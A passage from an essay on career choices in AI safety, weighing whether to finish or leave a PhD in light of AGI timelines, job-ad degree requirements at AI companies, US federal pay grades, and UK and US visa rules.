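Leaving is riskiest for students from abroad, because their right to stay usually depends on being enrolled. They should find out how a leave of absence or a new employer would affect their visa before they tell the university anything. Another commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* called American higher education one of the easiest ways for junior people to get long-term permission to work in the country. Students who came partly for that reason may lose the opportunity if they leave early.

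Leaving can also upset the advisor, whose reference the student may need for years. According to the post, it could also hurt other people in AI safety, presumably because an advisor who loses one safety researcher may hesitate to take another. Students can limit the damage by giving plenty of notice and finishing any paper that others depend on. Some jobs will still require a PhD, although American students may at least leave with a master's.

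### AI timelines and the option to leave

The usual argument from AI timelines treats a PhD as a fixed delay. 80,000 Hours refers readers to Alex Lawsen, one of its career advisers, who worked through this argument at the start of 2023. Lawsen used a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level abilities, would arrive. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed.

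That left a 91% chance that there was still time to do useful work. If work done after AGI arrives is worthless, a six-year delay cuts the value of a career to 41/91, or 45%, of what it would have been. The PhD must then make later work about 2.2 times as valuable to be worth the delay.

Lawsen didn't trust this result. Nobody can forecast AGI reliably, and that uncertainty should spread the probability over a wider range of dates. More importantly, a PhD isn't a pure delay. Lawsen compared it to an entry-level research job and mentioned a paper that Collin Burns wrote in only the second year of a PhD. People who skip the PhD also spend their first years learning, and some careers are closed to them. Lawsen concluded that how well a particular PhD suits a particular person usually matters more than timelines.

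Some of these points also count against doing a PhD. Lawsen acknowledged that a wider range of possible dates for AGI makes a very early arrival more likely too. If AGI comes early, it will probably come from the kind of advanced models that academics find hardest to study. A commenter argued that fewer people should do PhDs as forecasts get shorter, because a PhD has to suit them better to be worth it. That seems right, even if personal fit still matters more than forecasts.

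The 2023 forecast is too old for a student deciding in late 2026. The table below repeats the calculation for a range of current beliefs, assuming that AGI hasn't arrived yet and has the same chance of arriving each year. Like Lawsen's calculation, it assigns no value to work done during the PhD.

| Even chance that AGI arrives within | Career value left after a six-year delay | How much better a full PhD must make later work | Improvement needed each year |
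|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 8 times | 41% |
| 3 years | 25% | 4 times | 26% |
| 5 years | 44% | 2.3 times | 15% |
| 10 years | 66% | 1.5 times | 7% |
| 20 years | 81% | 1.2 times | 4% |

The last column shows how the option to leave changes the argument. Students can decide each year whether another year will improve their work enough, instead of deciding at the start whether all six are worth it. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years should stay while the PhD makes their work at least 15% more valuable each year than a job would. Many students probably learn that fast at first and more slowly later, in which case the best plan may be to start a PhD and leave after two or three years. The required improvement is smaller for students who do useful research during the PhD, and for those close to finishing, because the degree itself has value.

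The student can also leave in response to news. If an AI breakthrough cuts their estimate from ten years to five, the improvement they need rises from 7% to 15% a year, and the PhD may no longer provide it. But leaving helps only if the news comes early enough and somebody will hire them, so the option may be worth little to a student who has spent years on an unrelated topic.

Starting a PhD takes much longer than leaving one. Many applications are due in December for a start the following September, so someone who decides to apply in January may have to wait well over a year. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* therefore recommends applying even to people who are unsure, provided they don't have better plans. The author estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work, plus fees of about $80 per application. Applicants who receive an offer can see how AI develops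 before they start, but the author recommends telling the prospective advisor that they might not come.

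## Where the degree itself still counts

A student who leaves the day before defending the dissertation has had nearly the same training as one who graduates. Some employers would treat the two almost equally, but others wouldn't consider the student who left.

How much the degree counts depends largely on how well the person assessing an applicant can judge research ability directly. AI companies can read applicants' papers and watch them write code. Ministers and immigration officers usually can't judge research ability this way, so they rely more on the degree. Universities could, but they require the degree anyway.

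### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic's minimum requirement for a research scientist in interpretability, a job with a salary of $315,000 to $560,000, is a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". In another ad, Anthropic states the same minimum but also tells candidates that they don't need formal education credentials. These statements are consistent only because experience can replace the degree. Anthropic doesn't apply even this minimum to its fellowship programme.

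OpenAI's wording on degrees varies by role. In *Researcher, Alignment*, the ideal candidate has a "PhD or equivalent experience in research" in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is a more senior post, but it lists a PhD, a master's or equivalent experience as "nice to have but not required". For that post, OpenAI wants at least four years in a relevant field and a strong research record, which can consist of publications, open-source projects or internal work. OpenAI lists these points under the heading "You might thrive in this role if you", so they describe a good candidate and aren't strict conditions.

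Google DeepMind's job ads have the widest range of degree requirements. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) both require at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience. For *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, the company prefers a PhD but accepts equivalent experience, and it wants peer-reviewed publications either way. *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, plus two years of leading a research agenda. *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* (2025) has the strictest wording, with a line on education that lists a PhD and no alternative.

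DeepMind has had a reputation for requiring a PhD of research scientists but not of research engineers. Its safety researchers seem to have long been more flexible. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then at DeepMind, said he wanted to hire people with a machine learning PhD "or equivalent experience". An old DeepMind ad, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, also accepted equivalent practical experience.

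The safety team has since relaxed its degree requirements further. In February 2025, Google DeepMind told applicants that they could become research scientists without a PhD if they could show comparable research skill. In its latest hiring post, the team no longer distinguishes between scientists and engineers. It advertises for a "member of technical staff" and doesn't mention any degree.

These are only a dozen or so ads, but they show that many safety jobs at these three companies don't now require a PhD. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that people who wanted machine learning research positions, in academia or industry, would need one.

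### What counts as equivalent

Companies whose ads accept "equivalent experience" still expect applicants to have done research. They don't define the phrase, but publications are the most obvious evidence. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "kind of a portable credential", because people who have time to recognise good work don't care whether its author was at a prestigious university or working alone. A student who leaves a PhD with two strong papers keeps most of that credential. Fellowships are another way to earn it.

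It is hard to get people to spend time looking at an applicant's work. Nanda admits that busy researchers rely on shortcuts, and that they are more likely to look at someone's work if that person has a PhD from a prestigious lab. This gives the degree some value even where interviewers ignore it. Suppose a company interviews 10% of applicants with PhDs but only 5% of equally good applicants without one, and hires a fifth of the people it interviews from each group. Applicants with PhDs then have a 2% chance of being hired, compared with 1% for the others.

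Applicants can get around the first screen if someone at the company already knows their work. Nanda suggests writing to researchers there or meeting them at conferences. He says this often fails because researchers get so much email, but thinks it is well worth trying. He also recommends contacting junior staff, who have more time to reply than team leaders do.

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has the best recent figure on who gets hired. About half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous experience in machine learning, and some never went to college. So the company hires many people without a doctorate, but far more people with one than its formal minimum would suggest.

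The figure covers all technical staff, including engineers, and the share among researchers could be quite different. It also doesn't show whether the degree helps people get hired, because that depends on what share of applicants have one. If a quarter of applicants and half of the people hired have PhDs, an applicant with a PhD is three times as likely to get a job as one without. If half of applicants have PhDs, the two groups are equally likely to be hired. Even the threefold advantage could come from better research skills rather than the degree.

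### Leading research without a graduate degree

People who doubt the value of the credential often mention Nanda and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that neither has a graduate degree, and concludes that people in machine learning and AI safety value good work much more than credentials.

The two careers show that a PhD isn't a fixed requirement for leading research at a major AI company, but they are little help in estimating the odds of getting there without one. Nanda and Olah are well known in the field, while nobody keeps a list of people who skipped a PhD, hoped to lead research and never did. Both men also work on interpretability, where experiments are quick and cheap, so other fields may be harder to enter this way.

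Nanda attributes most of his success to luck. He entered interpretability when it was tiny, and says that people who join a fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced members without being unusually good. He joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but began running the team a few months later because its leader stepped down. Hundreds of people now work on interpretability, so a beginner today competes with many people who have more experience. Another field that is tiny now may offer the same route, but few people can tell in advance which one will grow.

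### Universities

The clearest reason to finish a PhD is to become a professor. 80,000 Hours says professors "definitely" need one, and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* agrees. A postdoc, the usual step before a professorship, is by definition a job for people who have the degree. Even four years of excellent training won't qualify someone for either job without the degree.

Professors supervise most PhD students, so a researcher who wants a career training people through this kind of apprenticeship generally has to finish a PhD first. This requirement affects the supply of mentors as well as individual careers.

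Universities are also especially important to theoretical AI safety, which uses mathematics to study how future systems might behave. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs for research contributors in this area are probably academic, and it includes PhD students in that group. Theorists in industry often, but not always, have a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center was open to hiring people with no research background.

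Someone who skips the degree may be able to get it later. Many British universities award a PhD by publication to people who submit a coherent set of published papers and defend it, although some offer this only to their own staff or graduates. A researcher who has published steadily in industry could return to academia this way, but this route isn't guaranteed.

### Government and policy

The US federal government ties education directly to pay. Most of its professional staff are paid on the General Schedule (GS) scale, and the Office of Personnel Management sets the qualifications for each grade. The table shows the education that qualifies someone for professional and scientific jobs without work experience.

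| Education | Most professional and scientific jobs | Research jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | GS-5, or GS-7 with very good grades | GS-5, or GS-7 with very good grades |
| Master's degree, or two years of graduate study | GS-9 | GS-9, or GS-11 with the completed master's |
| Three years of graduate study towards a PhD | GS-11 | GS-11 in some cases |
| Completed PhD | GS-11 | GS-12 |

In most of these jobs, a student who leaves after three years of a PhD qualifies for the same grade as one who finishes. The degree makes a difference in research jobs, where it can qualify someone to start at GS-12, with basic pay about 20% higher than at GS-11. Experience can also qualify people for the higher grades, so the advantage is largest at the start of a career.

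The federal government has been trying to rely less on degrees in hiring. The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, pushes agencies to test applicants' skills and involve experts in judging them. It should help capable people who left a PhD early, if agencies design good tests. But some federal occupations, including computer scientist, still have minimum education requirements.

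European rules put less weight on a doctorate. In 2024, the EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI law, began recruiting technology specialists in the highest of the four groups for contract staff. EU staff rules normally require people in that group to have completed at least three years of university, which a bachelor's degree satisfies.

In policy work, a PhD can help people persuade others to listen, as well as meet formal requirements. 80,000 Hours argued in 2017 that a machine learning PhD is good preparation for AI policy because it provides technical background and credibility with other policy people. Even *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, which otherwise argues against the degree, concedes that it can add credibility in governance and may help people rise higher in some organisations.

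Both sources rely on experience and opinion alone, but the claim is plausible. A legislator who hears two experts disagree about an AI model can't check the mathematics and may well trust the one with the doctorate. Kevin, the invented biosecurity specialist who wanted a credential as fast as possible, was worried about this audience. A student who leaves early doesn't get the title, and three years of graduate study won't count for as much with a legislator as they do under a federal pay rule.

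Other experience can substitute for the degree, however. Someone who has tested advanced models at a leading AI company can probably get people to listen to their views on AI without a doctorate. The PhD should matter more for people whose other experience, such as independent research, is hard for outsiders to recognise.

### Visas

Immigration officers can't judge research, and their rules often favour people with formal degrees. In Britain, international students who finish a PhD can stay for three years on a Graduate visa. Those who finish a bachelor's or master's get two years, which will fall to 18 months for people who apply from January 2027.

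A relevant doctorate also lowers the salary that an employer must pay to sponsor a Skilled Worker visa. Under the rules introduced in July 2025, the usual minimum is £41,700, but it is £33,400 for someone with a relevant STEM PhD. The minimum also depends on the usual pay for the occupation, and the PhD reduces that part too. The lower minimum could decide whether a small nonprofit can afford to hire someone from abroad, though it hardly matters at a leading AI company, which pays far more.

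In the United States, a master's degree brings many of the same immigration benefits as a doctorate. Of the 85,000 new H-1B work visas available each year under the cap, the government reserves 20,000 for people with a master's or higher degree from an American university. A master's is also enough for the main category of permanent residence for people with advanced degrees. A student who leaves an American PhD program with a master's keeps both advantages.

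The doctorate can still help with a national interest waiver, which lets qualifying applicants seek permanent residence without a job offer. Official guidance has treated an advanced degree in a relevant technical field, particularly a PhD, as an especially positive factor. This could help a researcher who wants to start an organisation or work independently, although they still have to show that the work itself matters.

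### Why most research leads have a PhD

The most cited statistic in favour of the degree is that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. 80,000 Hours gives no percentage, but the claim is believable. It could be true for any of three reasons, each with very different implications for someone deciding whether to finish theirs.

On the apprenticeship view, a PhD is valuable because of the training. If that is the only reason, a student who has had enough practice can leave before finishing without losing much.

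Selection would produce the same statistic even if PhDs taught nothing. 80,000 Hours estimates that applicants to a top-20 machine learning programme probably need something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. People who can do that before they start are already unusually good at research. 80,000 Hours also treats admission as a test of ability when it tells readers who could get into a top-10 programme that doing so would put them on track to become a research lead. Ambition adds to the effect, because people who want to lead research have long heard that they should do a PhD.

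The remaining explanation is signalling, in which the degree persuades employers to give someone the chance to lead. If companies choose PhD holders for senior jobs, most leads will have PhDs whether or not the training was good. Past hiring rules may matter more than present ones, because many of today's leads started their careers when research jobs were harder to get without the degree. The share of leads with PhDs could therefore stay high for years after employers stop caring about the degree.

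All three are probably partly true. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to compare people who finished a PhD, people who left just before finishing, and people who were admitted but never enrolled.

| If the cause is only | Finished | Left just before finishing | Admitted but never enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many become leads | Almost as many | Few |
| Selection | Many | Many | Many |
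| Signalling | Many | Few | Few |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of admitted students who finished the PhD were leading research ten years after admission, compared with 26% of those who left just before finishing and 16% of those who never enrolled. The completed degree would then account for 4 percentage points and the training for 10. If only 6% of otherwise similar rejected applicants were leading research, selection would account for another 10 points.

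People who turn down a PhD learn things elsewhere, so the second difference, of 10 points, would show how much better the PhD trained people than whatever they did instead. That is the more useful number for someone choosing between a PhD and a job.

Comparing graduates with people who left their PhDs would be hard because people don't leave at random. Josh Engels left for a job at Google DeepMind. A group full of people like him would do better than many graduates, and the degree would look worthless. If most of the group left because their research was going badly, they would do worse than graduates for reasons unrelated to the missing title, and the degree would look more valuable than it is. People who never enrolled also differ from graduates, since many presumably had an excellent alternative.

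The best evidence would come from students who had to leave for reasons unrelated to their ability, as some unfortunately have because of the American funding cuts. Researchers could compare students who lost their grants with similar students in the same departments who kept theirs, much as Waldinger used the dismissals of professors in Nazi Germany. But most of the affected students wouldn't have been close to finishing, so the comparison would combine the effects of losing training and losing the credential. The study would also take years.

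### What studies of finishing a degree can tell us

For decades, economists have looked for a "sheepskin effect", a jump in pay on completing a degree that is larger than another year of study would normally bring. The name comes from the material of old diplomas. American data show such jumps for high school and college graduates, and many economists have interpreted them as evidence that employers pay for the credential.

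But people who finish also differ from people who don't. To account for this, Damon Clark and Paco Martorell studied students in Texas and Florida who had one last chance to pass the exam required for high school graduation. Students who barely passed had almost the same skills as those who barely failed, but were much more likely to get a diploma. The two groups later earned nearly the same amount. This suggests that selection explains at least some of the apparent sheepskin effect in simpler studies.

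We can't assume that the high school finding applies to PhDs. Few jobs formally distinguish between people on either side of a pass mark, but universities hiring professors do distinguish between candidates with and without a doctorate, and that rule itself makes the degree matter.

Good evidence on doctorates is scarce, partly because large government surveys often record only the highest degree a person has completed. Someone who left a PhD in the fifth year then looks the same as someone who stopped after a one-year master's, so economists can't separate the value of the title from the value of the years spent earning it. Studies of pay would also miss much of what matters in AI safety, where a researcher may accept a lower salary for the freedom to lead a project.
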